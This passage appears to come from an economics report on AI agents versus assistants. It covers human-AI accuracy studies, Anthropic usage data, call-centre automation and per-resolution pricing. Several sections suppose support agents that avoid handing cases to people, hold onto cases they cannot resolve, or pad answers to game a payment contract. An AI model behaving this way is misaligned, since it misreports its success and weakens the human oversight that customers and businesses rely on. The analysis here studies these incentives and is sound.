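| Results combined | 370, from 106 experiments | 1,955, from 420 papers |
| Person with AI, compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. The −0.35 figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The results also vary widely between experiments, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

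Adding a person helps when the person is better than the AI at the task. In the 2024 data, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), combinations of a person and an AI gained 0.46 when the person was better and lost 0.54 when the AI was better. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. The people in that example were also poor at judging when to trust the AI. In radiology, AI predictions failed to improve average performance because radiologists gave them too little weight.

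Some experiments have found that people can improve the results even of an AI that is stronger than they are. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed answers from 667 people to 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants answered questions alone and then in conversation with one of two models.

- Alone, people got 55.5% right, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 71% and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B got 39%.
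- With other differences accounted for, GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16.
- People with either model did better than people alone, and people with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone.
- People improved even on questions that the AI couldn't answer by itself, which they could not have done by copying it.

Being able to converse with the AI seems to matter. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received fixed advice from an AI and couldn't reply to it. They gained only on questions the AI got right, and on every question it got wrong, they did worse than people working alone. Approving an agent's finished result with a button is more like receiving fixed advice than having a conversation, so the benefits of working with an assistant may not carry over to reviewing an agent.

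Newer models leave people less to contribute. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered 71% of the questions correctly, so a person could add at most 29 points. With a model that answered 97% correctly, a person could add at most three, and someone who scores 55.5% alone could easily lose more than that by overruling it. On questions with a definite answer that the AI usually gets right, adding a person now tends to lower accuracy, or to raise it too little to pay for the person's time.

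People seem to add more when they create something or divide the work with AI. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that content creation was an exception to the general loss in the 2024 meta-analysis. It also describes a field experiment at Procter & Gamble in which teams working with AI performed best. In the 2026 update, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is only a correlation. If this pattern holds up, it favours products that give people their own share of the work over products that have them check the AI's.

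### Verifiable and open-ended work

Verifiable work has a result that is easy to test, such as a program that must pass a set of tests or an invoice total that must match a purchase order. Open-ended work, such as advising a client on whether to settle a lawsuit, has no such test, and experts may still disagree about the answer years later. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two.

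One reason is that developers can train a model on millions of verifiable problems and reward it automatically for correct results. Customers can use the same tests to check the agent's work. In the earlier $10 example, a human check cost $2 and lowered the error rate from 4% to 1%. If software could do the same for five cents, the agent would be worth $9.45 per task when errors cost $50 and $7.95 when they cost $200, compared with $7.50 and $6.00 with a human reviewer. Adding a perfect $2 human check to the software would at best break even, because the remaining errors cost an average of no more than $2 per task.

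Full autonomy therefore pays off first where software can check the work, which also makes it easier for a vendor to charge by outcome. But tests catch only the faults that someone thought to test for. A program can pass all its tests and still be insecure, and a customer who stops writing to a support agent may have given up without getting help.

In open-ended work, checking becomes the scarce resource. Quispe and Xu cite a 2026 model by Christian Catalini and colleagues in which AI keeps getting cheaper but people can still verify only so much of its output, which limits how much useful work gets done. In Quispe and Xu's own model, code that an agent writes is worth nothing to a developer who can't specify what she wants and verify what she gets.

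They also tracked 5,346 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In the month when developers first used Claude Code, the number of programming languages they worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9. Some of them probably adopted the tool because they were starting a project in an unfamiliar language, so the tool may not have caused the whole increase. But this way of working combines autonomy with human direction. Claude Code edits files and runs tests by itself, while the developer chooses the project and decides whether the result is good enough to release.

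Vendors may still invest too little in products that make such judgements easier. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen argue that market forces alone may not produce the best tools for people working with AI, because early designs often become industry standards even when better ones exist.

### When a wage benchmark favours an assistant

A vendor that prices against wages would still choose an assistant if the assistant could lower the hourly wage as well as the hours. Demirer and colleagues give the example of a step that takes an expert five hours at 5 an hour, which costs 25. With AI, a worker paid 1 an hour can do the step, but the AI succeeds only once in eight one-hour attempts. The step then takes eight hours and costs 8. A vendor that counted only time saved would miss this cut of about two-thirds in payroll.

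The same effect changes the ranking in the $10 example, where the assistant saved 30% of a worker's time, worth $3. If it also let someone on half the wage do the task, the labour would cost $3.50 and the assistant would be worth $6.50. It would then beat both the unsupervised and the reviewed agent whenever an error cost more than $150, down from $500. If the reviewer could also be someone on half the wage, the threshold would be $250. These results depend on the cheaper worker catching mistakes as well as the expert did, which is most plausible when the assistant explains its reasoning and the work is easy to check.

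An assistant can also be the better product when the customer has to keep the employee. A school that automates only a tutor's worksheets still needs the tutor, so the vendor can charge only for better teaching or for the extra students the tutor can take on. A law requiring a person to make the decision would have a similar effect.

Keeping a human in the work can also pay better when a product has few customers. A company selling species-identification software to a few hundred zoologists can't spread the cost of near-perfect accuracy across as many buyers as a company selling invoice software to a million businesses. The species-identification company would do better to sell a tool that narrows 250 species down to five and leaves the choice to the zoologist, at least until a general-purpose model can identify the species without special training.

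In open-ended work, the alternative to an assistant is an agent whose work a person reviews at the end. Using the agent is cheaper if the reviewer can judge a finished legal memo in a fifth of the time it takes to write one. But if she has to reread the cases and redo the reasoning before she can trust the memo, the agent saves her little time, and she may prefer an assistant she can question while she writes it herself.

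## Are developers and customers moving from assistance to autonomy?

People are handing AI agents longer and larger pieces of work than they did a year ago, most clearly in programming. But in most of the work researchers have measured, a person still picks the task, and ordinary chat has barely moved toward automation since late 2025. Coding tools became more autonomous under several ways of charging, and one of the tools was free, so pricing against wages can't be the main reason for that shift. It may have sped up the move toward autonomy in customer service, but nobody seems to have published the data that would show this.

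Most of the usage figures come from Anthropic, which sees only how people use Claude and has a product to sell.

### About half of chat is still collaborative

Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports in which a Claude model sorts samples of conversations by how the user works with Claude. Anthropic counts a conversation as automation if the user gives an instruction and takes the result ("translate this document") or sends the work back with corrections ("make it more casual"). It counts a conversation as augmentation if the user works through a task with Claude, asks Claude to check their own work, or uses Claude to learn about a subject.

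Automating a task in this sense is very different from handing it to an autonomous agent. Someone who asks Claude to translate a letter has automated the translation, but she still reads it before posting it herself.

Augmentation fell from 57% of conversations on Claude.ai, the chat site, in January 2025 to 52% that November, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). It rose to 53% in February 2026, PPC Land reported. A one-point rise could easily come from a change in who was using Claude. Anthropic (2026) found that personal use grew from 35% to 42% of conversations over those three months, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Coding was also moving from chat to Claude Code, so some of the people most willing to delegate had probably left the sample.

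Businesses that connect their own software to Claude, often with nobody typing, automate more than people using chat. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of these business uses followed automated patterns, compared with about 50% in chat. Automated use was still dominant in the January 2026 edition of its report but fell sharply in the March edition.

PPC Land attributes that fall to a change in how the workflows were classified, so it doesn't show that businesses were taking work back from AI. Claude Code had come to supply much of the business traffic, and it splits a coding job into many small requests that Anthropic labels separately. A fragment of a session that a programmer is directing can look quite different from an automated billing reply. Meanwhile, two heavily automated kinds of work at least doubled their share of business traffic in three months: sales outreach, such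 as researching leads and drafting cold emails, and monitoring markets and proposing trades.

### The same task, delegated more

In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) measured autonomy more directly, using a classifier to rate how much Claude decided on its own in each conversation, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, for 26 of the 31 kinds of output compared. The average difference across all conversations was 0.37 points.

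About a third of that difference arose because people ask Claude Code for different things, and the rest because they delegate more of the work when the task is the same. The typical conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds in chat or Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code.

More capable models explain only part of this gap. Opus, then Anthropic's strongest widely used class of model, ran 54% of Claude Code sessions, compared with 10% of chat and Cowork sessions. But among conversations that used the mid-range Sonnet models, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model, which supports Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is a design choice. Some of the gap could also come from differences between users, since people who open a coding agent to write a blog post are presumably comfortable with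 delegating.

In the June data, conversations about the work of the best-paid third of occupations used 2.07 times as many tokens as those about the worst-paid third. Marketing managers, for instance, earn about twice as much per hour as editors, and conversations about their tasks used roughly 2.5 times as many tokens. A developer that charges by the token therefore already collects more for better-paid work, even without basing its prices on wages. The relationship is loose, however. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about their tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens.

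Users in the best-paid occupations stayed involved as token use rose. They took 1.53 times as many turns and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn, so it wrote about 2.05 times as much overall. Anthropic reads this as closer to augmentation than replacement. Across kinds of output, however, those that gave Claude more autonomy also tended to use more tokens (correlation 0.68). So token revenue rises with human involvement in the first comparison and with delegation in the second.

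### Longer runs, fewer approvals

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how long Claude Code works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the 99.9th-percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It has shortened somewhat since mid-January. Anthropic suggests that a doubling of the number of users may have changed the mix of sessions, and that people back from the holidays may have moved from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

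Long unattended runs were growing quickly, but they made up only one in a thousand turns, and most people were still checking in every minute or so. Running time is an imperfect measure of autonomy, because a faster model needs less time to do the same work.

Claude Code asks for approval before each action unless the user changes the setting. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently switched from approving every step to watching for problems. In chat, experience seems to have the opposite effect. People who had used Claude for at least six months gave fewer one-shot instructions than newer users and more often worked through tasks with it.

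Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions that agents took through its business interface, about half of them in software engineering. There appeared to be some human involvement in 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. The share with some human involvement was 87% on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on the most complex. These figures could be too high or too low, because a Claude model judged the actions from limited context and a customer's staff may check the work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Long jobs also count for more, because Anthropic sampled actions rather than projects.

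### People decide what, agents decide how

A person can direct a project without approving any of the AI's individual actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier identified the meaningful decisions in each session, labelled each one as planning (what to do, and what counts as done) or execution (which files to change, what code to write), and attributed it to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

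Each prompt set off about ten actions by Claude. Prompts from people who knew the subject well set off about 12, compared with five for novices. Novices' sessions reached a success that Anthropic could verify, for example by passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for everyone from intermediate level up. In this data, delegation goes along with knowing what to ask for. But Anthropic left out sessions that run with no user present, which it says are a substantial share of activity, so the data covers how people divide the work with Claude when they are present but not how often they are absent.

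Google DeepMind's figures look similar. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, which implies that around one in eight did not. "Steer" could mean anything from rewriting half the change to typing one sentence at the start, so the 88% probably includes a good deal of work that the agent did alone after someone asked for it.

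Quispe and Xu found that the GitHub developers they followed worked in more programming languages after adopting Claude Code. About two-thirds of that increase remained when they excluded every change that Claude was recorded as co-writing. Developers who had previously worked in few languages took up two to three times as many new ones as equally active generalists. These results suggest that agents were not simply taking over developers' existing work, since that should have narrowed the developers' own contributions. As with the study's main result, the timing of adoption may explain part of the broadening.

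Anthropic's own staff show where heavy delegation can lead. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Yet agents spent 80% of session time waiting for a person, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. Reading everything their agents wrote would have taken even non-technical employees half the working week.

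Waiting for approvals gives any heavy user a reason to cut back on them, whatever the vendor charges. Anthropic's staff reached six agent hours for every human hour, even though they aren't ordinary customers choosing between price plans. But they work under what one of them called "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything.

### What workers wanted, and what startups built

Employees might choose differently from the companies that buy the software. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations to rate from 1 to 5 how much they would want an AI to do particular tasks of theirs completely. Before answering, the workers considered whether they enjoyed the task and whether losing it might threaten their job. For 46.1% of the 844 tasks, the average rating was above the midpoint of 3. Few averages were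 near either end of the scale, with about 7% at 4 or more and 6% at 2 or less. The most common reason for wanting automation, given in 69% of favourable responses, was to free up time for more valuable work.

Shao and colleagues also had 52 AI researchers and practitioners rate whether current systems could do each task. They combined the two sets of ratings to divide the tasks into four zones.

| | AI can do the task | AI can't do it yet |
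|---|---|---|
| Workers want it automated | "Green light" | Research opportunity |
| Workers don't want it automated | "Red light" | Low priority |

Shao and colleagues then matched companies funded by Y Combinator, a well-known backer of startups, to the tasks their products address. Of those matches, 41.0% fell in the two zones where workers didn't want automation. They call this a critical mismatch, but the figure may be weaker evidence than that suggests. About 54% of all the tasks scored at or below the midpoint for workers' desire for automation. If that is the dividing line, startups that picked tasks at random would have landed on unwanted automation more often than these did. The count also gives companies equal weight regardless of size, so it doesn't measure money invested.

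Workers generally preferred to keep a fairly large role. In 45.2% of the occupations, workers most often wanted an equal partnership with the AI. But employers sign the AI contracts, and they may want a task automated for exactly the reason that a worker doesn't.

The audit can't separate the effect of wages from the effect of what AI is good at. The startups clustered in software development and business analysis, which pay well, but software is also where AI agents work best and where early customers are easiest to find. The experts gave their ratings between January and May 2025, when coding agents were just reaching the mass market, so they would surely rate many tasks as more feasible today.

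### Klarna, Salesforce and the call centres

Vendors compare their products with workers most openly in customer service, which also has the best-known cases of replacement. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an assistant built on OpenAI's models had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month. Klarna described this as the work of 700 full-time agents and expected it to add $40 million to that year's profit, or about $57,000 per agent. Many of the people who had answered those chats worked for outsourcing firms, so Klarna could cut back on outsourcing without laying off its own employees, much as Bek advises.

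In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost, which had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people to work remotely on flexible hours so that customers could always reach a human. The return to human agents was partial, starting with a small pilot, and by late 2025 Klarna said its assistant was doing the work of more than 800 full-time agents. In terms of the $10 example, Klarna seems to have underestimated the cost of errors on harder cases and added people for those, while the assistant kept the easy ones.

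Salesforce made a larger cut. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in 2025 that the company had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI agents were handling around half of customer conversations. Salesforce said it had moved hundreds of those people to other jobs and stopped filling vacant support posts. The agents were Agentforce, a product Salesforce sells, so Benioff's statement was also advertising.

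Employment across the industry has fallen much less. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in October 2026 that global call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, a fall of a little under 2% a year. The decline, which ended more than a decade of growth, began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on took other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

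The Philippines, one of the largest providers of outsourced call centres, seems to contradict this. The country's industry association says its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025, The Straits Times reported in November 2026. The association's count includes firms that do other office work, and it has an incentive to report growth, but both figures can be true. If companies in rich countries automate some calls and send others to the Philippines, total employment can fall while Philippine employment rises. A decline that starts in rich countries fits the economists' prediction that companies automate expensive labour first. It would look much the same if companies there had simply adopted AI sooner, or if the work had moved abroad for reasons unrelated to AI.

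*Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews that Anthropic's economists conducted at 58 customer firms, also reports few cases of AI replacing workers outright. Two-thirds of the firms had hired fewer people because of AI and nine had cut outsourcing, including customer service, but only two had eliminated jobs through automation and laid people off, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of the study. Of the uses with a clear benefit, 55% raised the firm's output and 19% cut its costs. A smaller payroll is an awkward sales pitch to customers who mostly want more output, although firms that use AI instead of hiring also save on wages.

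### Did pricing cause the shift?

In coding, products with wage-benchmarked or outcome pricing neither became autonomous first nor went further, as they should have if that pricing were driving autonomy. Quispe and Xu date the arrival of mass-market coding agents to between November 2024 and May 2025, when several rival companies released them almost together. The table lists Quispe and Xu's dates for five tools and how each company charged at launch.

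| Tool | Agent released | How the company charged at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | November 2024 | Monthly subscription per user |
| GitHub Copilot | February 2025 | Monthly fee per user |
| Claude Code | February 2025 | By the token, and later also through subscriptions |
| OpenAI's Codex | May 2025 | Included in ChatGPT subscriptions |
| Google's Gemini CLI | June 2025 | Free for individuals, up to a daily limit |

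None of the five charged for finished work or based its price on a programmer's salary. They did all have better models. On SWE-bench, a test in which an AI fixes real problems in software projects, the best model solved 1.96% of the tasks in late 2023. On a version of the test that people had checked for fairness, models reached 33% in August 2024, 49% that October and more than 70% by May 2025. An agent that fails 98% of the time is hard to sell at any price, so it makes sense that several companies launched agents soon after models improved.

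Capability doesn't explain everything. Anthropic found that the longest Claude Code turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, and suggests that users were coming to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious work. The rise in automatic approval among experienced users fits that explanation, since users have to choose it over the default. The difference between Claude Code and chat on the same model is also hard to attribute to pricing, because Anthropic has sold both in the same subscriptions.

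In coding, greater autonomy seems mostly to have changed pricing, rather than the reverse. A fixed monthly fee works when typing speed limits how much computing a user can consume, but an agent that runs for an hour can use more than the fee covers. In June 2025, within months of releasing their agents, both GitHub and Cursor tied what subscribers paid more closely to what they used. The companies had made their products more autonomous even though their pricing gave them a reason not to, presumably because they would otherwise have lost users to each other.

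Customer service is better evidence for the opposing view, because per-resolution fees and highly autonomous agents appear together there. But the fees may be a result of the autonomy. A vendor can charge for a resolved ticket only if its agent can resolve one, and support requests are repetitive and easy to count. Klarna and Salesforce are also poor evidence that pricing has an effect. Klarna built its own assistant using OpenAI's models, which OpenAI sells to developers by the token, and Salesforce used its own product, so neither was paying an outside vendor a fee based on wages. They automated to save wages, just as growers did when they bought tomato harvesters.

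The wage itself therefore seems to matter in customer service, but these comparisons don't show that pricing against it has a separate effect. They may be too coarse to detect one. For example, compared with a vendor that had the same technology but charged by the seat, Sierra or Fin might release a new ability a few months sooner or make its agent slower to hand a customer to a person.

### How to isolate the effect of price

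A vendor could test part of this by selling one agent to two randomly chosen groups of customers, charging one group by the seat and the other by the resolved ticket, and comparing how often the agent hands a case to a person. If the agent hands over 30% of tickets under seat pricing, the vendor would need about 8,000 tickets in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 28%. A support team that receives 400 tickets a day would reach that number in 20 days. Recruiting enough customers would be harder, because tickets from the same company tend to resemble each other and 8,000 from a single firm would prove little. The vendor would also have to check whether the customers' problems were solved, since an agent can also hand over fewer cases by keeping ones it can't resolve.

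That experiment would show how price affects the way a vendor and its customers run an existing agent, but not whether it affects what developers decide to build, which takes longer and involves few companies. To study that, researchers could compare companies that sell in countries with different wages, as the patent study of machine makers did. Fin charges the same $0.99 in Manila and Zurich, while a vendor that sets its price at a fixed share of local wages would charge several times more in Zurich than in Manila. Both vendors have some reason to favour Zurich, because customers there save more by automating. If pricing has an effect of its own, the vendor that follows wages should put more of its development effort into German-speaking agents than Fin does, even after accounting for that difference in demand.

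Salesforce moved Agentforce from a charge per conversation to a charge per action and then toward a fee per user, while the product stayed broadly the same. It could run something close to an experiment by comparing customers who switched early with those who stayed on their old contracts. The comparison would be imperfect because customers partly chose their own contracts and the original $2 charge per conversation applied whether or not the agent solved the problem.

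Salesforce, Fin and Sierra presumably have the billing and handover records that such studies need, but none appears to have published a study or given outside researchers the data to do one.

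## What happens to human oversight when a vendor is paid for finished work?

A vendor that is paid for each finished case has a reason to keep people out of the case, and current contracts only partly offset this. Three well-known customer service vendors charge nothing for most cases that their AI agents hand to a person, and all three can charge when a customer stops replying. If an answer turns out to be wrong, the vendor usually loses its fee at most, and the customer bears the rest of the loss. A vendor that bills by the token doesn't lose even its fee, so outcome pricing gives vendors some reason to check their agents' work, though mainly when checking costs very little.

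### The multitask problem

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why this happens in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). An employer wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. If it pays for the things it can measure, the worker puts more effort into those and less into the rest. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which might lead teachers to neglect the pupils' curiosity and creative thinking.

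Suppose a company can measure how many support cases a worker closes but not how accurate the answers are. One more unit of effort on closing cases is worth *v* to the company, and one more unit on accuracy is worth *a*. Each extra unit spent on closing takes *d* units away from accuracy. Leaving aside the worker's dislike of risk, the best bonus per unit of closing effort is

*v* − *d* × *a*.

If *v* is $3, *a* is $4 and *d* is one half, the best bonus is $1, a third of what closing cases is worth. If *d* is three quarters, the best bonus is zero and the company should pay a flat salary. If the work that closes cases also makes answers more accurate, *d* is negative and the company should pay a bonus of more than $3.

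For an AI vendor, effort means engineering time, the computing used on each case, and settings such as how uncertain an agent must be before it escalates to a person. Customers can easily see closed cases and response times on a dashboard, but they have much more trouble seeing whether answers were accurate, whether the agent flagged its uncertainty, or whether it should have escalated sooner. The effect of paying per case depends heavily on how a resolved case is defined. It might improve all three if only good answers earn the fee, but it is more likely to harm them if a wrong answer earns the fee whenever nobody complains.

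### When is a case resolved?

In 2025, Salesforce moved Agentforce away from its charge of $2 per conversation. It brought back the $2 price in July 2026, this time per resolution, for a ready-made Help Agent. In September, it completed its purchase of Fin (Salesforce, 2026). Help Agent and Fin still have different rules, and Zendesk has a third set.

| | Fin | Zendesk | Salesforce Help Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
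| Fee per resolution | $0.99 | $1.50, if bought in advance (2025) | $2 |
| When silence counts | After 24 hours, when Fin runs on another company's helpdesk | After 72 hours, if a language model judges the request resolved | After two hours in chat or ten minutes by phone |
| If the customer asks for a person | Usually no charge | No charge | No charge, unless the customer's final feedback is explicitly positive |

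According to Sher in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Fin charges when a customer goes silent after an answer, even if the customer left in frustration, but it escalates at no charge if it detects the frustration. Silence doesn't count if the agent's last message was a clarifying question. Fin also removes the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation. In August 2026, a user on the company's forum asked about customers who return some other way, in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*. The published rule doesn't cover someone who gives up on the chat and telephones instead.

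When Salesforce announced its Help Agent, it promised no charge if a customer "walks away unhappy". But under the formal definition that Salesforce's Prasad Raje gave Martin in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, a session counts as resolved if it has at least two turns of messages, the last feedback isn't explicitly negative, and the customer doesn't escalate. Salesforce can therefore charge a business $2 when an unhappy customer just closes the tab. Raje said Salesforce can't see why people leave or what they do next.

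Zendesk's terms are stricter. Since May 2026, it has charged only for "verified" resolutions, in which a language model reads the conversation after 72 hours of silence and judges that the AI agent dealt with the request. Silent cases that fail the check are called "contained" resolutions and are free. The check should catch an agent that ignored the question, but it may miss a confident answer based on an out-of-date refund policy, because the conversation would look fine.

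The vendors have noticed the weaknesses in each other's methods. Zendesk criticises companies that log a resolution after a short wait whether or not the customer got help. Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* objects to vendors whose own AI grades the work they bill for, which it calls a conflict of interest. Both criticisms seem fair, and both come from companies with a rival product to sell. (Fin's proposed remedy includes a quality score that its own AI produces.)

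Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of how many silent customers got a wrong answer. In the forum post *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, one Fin customer described reviewing a month of tickets. Fin had taken part in 40 and marked 16 as resolved, but the customer judged that nine of those had not been solved, which would reduce the resolution rate from 40% to 17.5%. The sample is tiny and comes from someone with a complaint, so it shows that the problem occurs but not how common it is.

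Managers can also misread a success rate that isn't tied to the bill. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) explains that the company's automated resolution rate will now include contained cases as well as verified ones. If 500 of 1,000 conversations pass the check and another 150 fail it but end because the user stops replying, the reported rate rises from 50% to 65% with no change in service. The business using the agent pays the same, but a manager deciding how many support staff to keep might mistake the higher rate for an improvement.

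### The price of handing over a case

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, and could instead pass it to a person whose time costs $10. If the agent gets it wrong, half of customers reply and half don't, and each uncorrected error costs the business $50. On Fin's terms, the vendor earns an average of 74 cents if the agent answers and nothing if it passes the question on. Before the fee, letting the agent answer costs the business about $5 more than using a person, and would save money only if the agent were more than two-thirds likely to be right. The vendor, however, profits whenever its average fee exceeds its computing costs.

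The vendor doesn't fully control this choice. Fin's customers can write their own escalation rules, and they don't pay for handovers that follow account-wide rules. A business that knows which questions are risky can send them straight to staff. The incentive matters most in cases the business didn't foresee, where the agent's default settings determine whether it hands over.

Intercom has also changed Fin's pricing in line with Holmström and Milgrom's argument. It now charges the same $0.99 when Fin completes a procedure that the customer designed to end with a handover to a person. Intercom said this lets customers include a human agent where compliance rules require one. Because Intercom earns as much from a planned handover as from a case Fin finishes alone, it has no financial reason to avoid planned handovers. But it still earns nothing when Fin escalates a case because of unexpected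 uncertainty.

Other prices create the opposite incentive. When Fin screens sales enquiries, it charges $9.99 for each prospect it judges suitable and $0.99 for each one it rejects, so a lenient agent brings in more money. Salespeople would probably notice if many of their calls were with unsuitable prospects, which limits how far this could go. Fin also promises high-volume customers in a special programme $1 million if their resolution rate doesn't reach 65%, which is as much as it would earn from about a million resolutions. The guarantee is a strong commitment to performance, but it covers the measured rate, which includes customers who stopped replying.

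### Who pays for a wrong answer?

The business that deploys the agent bears nearly all the cost of its mistakes. In its AI terms, Intercom tells customers not to rely on the output without evaluating it independently, including by human review, and gives no warranty or indemnity for what the AI writes. Intercom's *Terms of Service* (2025) excludes liability for the results of messages sent through its software. The general warranty promises only that the service will work substantially as documented. If it doesn't, Intercom can repair the fault, or either side can end the contract with a refund of unused prepaid fees.

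For most claims, the terms also exclude lost profits and cap the company's total liability at the previous 12 months' fees. A business that buys 10,000 resolutions a month pays Fin $118,800 a year, so if it won a claim, it could recover little more than that plus its seat fees. Large customers may negotiate better terms.

Under Fin's billing rules, a business that follows the advice to use human review can pay an employee to supervise the agent and also pay the vendor for answers the employee had to correct. Fin counts a case as resolved even if an employee sees a wrong answer and steps in before the customer asks for help. In *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, a user named bosbeest complained in February 2025 of paying for such cases.

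Intercom's *Fin Guarantee* (2025) lets a dissatisfied new customer reclaim up to $1 million within 90 days, provided it has used Fin in at least 250 paid conversations. The refund covers only what the customer spent on Fin. If Fin invented a discount and a shop honoured it, the shop could recover its fees but not the cost of the discount.

When Martin asked Salesforce how a business could dispute a resolution, Raje offered session counts and full transcripts to verify that Salesforce had applied its rules correctly. But a transcript can show that Salesforce followed its rules even when the agent's answer was wrong. Mansfield, a consultant who negotiates software contracts for buyers, advises them to write definitions, billing reports and a remedy into the order form rather than accept informal assurances.

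Vendors that don't charge for outcomes also disclaim responsibility for errors. Cognition, which bills for computing, rejects liability in its *Master Services Agreement* for anything that results from a customer accepting output or failing to review it. OpenAI makes business customers solely responsible for judging whether output is accurate enough for their purpose. Charging for outcomes instead of tokens has so far changed who pays for an unsuccessful attempt, but the customer still bears the damage from a wrong answer.

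Zendesk limits the damage its AI agents can do partly by restricting how customers use them. Its *AI Services Addendum* forbids uses that count as high-risk under the European Union's AI Act. This keeps the agents from making some of the most damaging mistakes, but Zendesk doesn't have to pay for the others.

### How much checking will a vendor pay for?

Any vendor can eventually lose a dissatisfied customer, but only one with outcome pricing, such as a fee per resolution, earns less on its next invoice when a customer rejects an answer.

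But the loss is small. In the earlier $10 example, a $2 human check reduced the error rate from 4% to 1%. If customers noticed every error and refused to pay for it, the check would save Fin 3% of its $0.99 fee, or about three cents. Salesforce would save six cents and Sierra, with its $5 fee, 15 cents. None of them would spend $2 to save so little. The same check can save the customer several dollars when errors are expensive. A vendor with only its fee at stake will therefore buy automated checks that cost a cent or two and leave human review to the customer.

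A vendor that wants the customer to renew has more reason to check its work. Checking all 10,000 monthly cases for the customer above would cost $240,000 a year, twice what the customer pays. Checking a random 2% would cost $4,800, which is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of losing the account by more than about four percentage points, ignoring computing costs. A sensible vendor might well pay for the sample, because it can reveal a recurring fault before the customer notices, even though it will miss most individual errors.

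Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen think better contracts could do more. They model an AI agent as maximising its payment minus the cost of its work, partly because the company that provides it does the same. Paying for performance could then improve the work, but the user has to measure performance, and measuring it well costs money. Often another AI judges the work, and it makes errors too.

In one experiment, a provider secretly chooses which of three models answers a request, and the user wants the best and most expensive one, GPT-4o. The user can see the length of the answer for free, and can pay a stronger model to help judge its quality. Under the best contract, the user inspects only short answers, paying 47 cents for each one that passes and three cents for any answer of at least 250 tokens. This leaves the user 14% better off than a contract based on length alone.

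The provider in this experiment can choose only the model. A real provider could also change the length of its answers. Under the contract, it would earn more by keeping a good answer under 250 tokens, so that the user inspects it, and by padding one that has almost no chance of passing. This is the multitask problem again, and it might eliminate the 14% gain.

Adding a second payment that depends on a later result can reduce the problem. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen cite Amazon's guidance on AI agents, which suggests that customers of a recruitment agent pay one fee for each candidate who passes its screening and another for each successful hire. If the vendor earned only the screening fee, its agent might pass too many people. The number of hires would be harder for the vendor to inflate, because hiring comes later and depends on someone outside its control.

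Their approach is meant to replace some human supervision. They point out that someone who delegates a program to many coding agents does not intend to read every line. They want agents whose aims match the user's, and they concede that how an AI responds to payment depends on its training.

### Reviewers who approve by habit

In their contracts, vendors assume that the customer reviews what the AI writes, but Info-Tech's *Zendesk Bets on AI That Solves, Not Just Deflects* reports that most contact centres check only a small share of their conversations. People who do check can also miss errors.

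To stop an error, a reviewer needs to see the work before it takes effect, time to examine it, and some evidence besides the agent's own account. A reviewer with a queue of plausible drafts and a target to meet has formal authority to reject them, but will probably approve nearly all of them.

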